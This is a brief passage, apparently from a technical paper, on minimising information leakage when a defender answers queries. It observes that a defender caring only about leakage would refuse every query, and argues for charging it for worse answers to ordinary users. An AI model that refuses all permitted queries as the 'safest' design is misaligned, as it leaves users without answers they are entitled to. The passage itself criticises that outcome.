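where I(p; a, d) is the immediate information gain and p′ is the belief after answer y. If refusing to answer is one of the rules, the minimum is always 0, because a defender who cares only about leakage would refuse every query. A useful version would have to charge the defender for each worse answer that an ordinary user receives.
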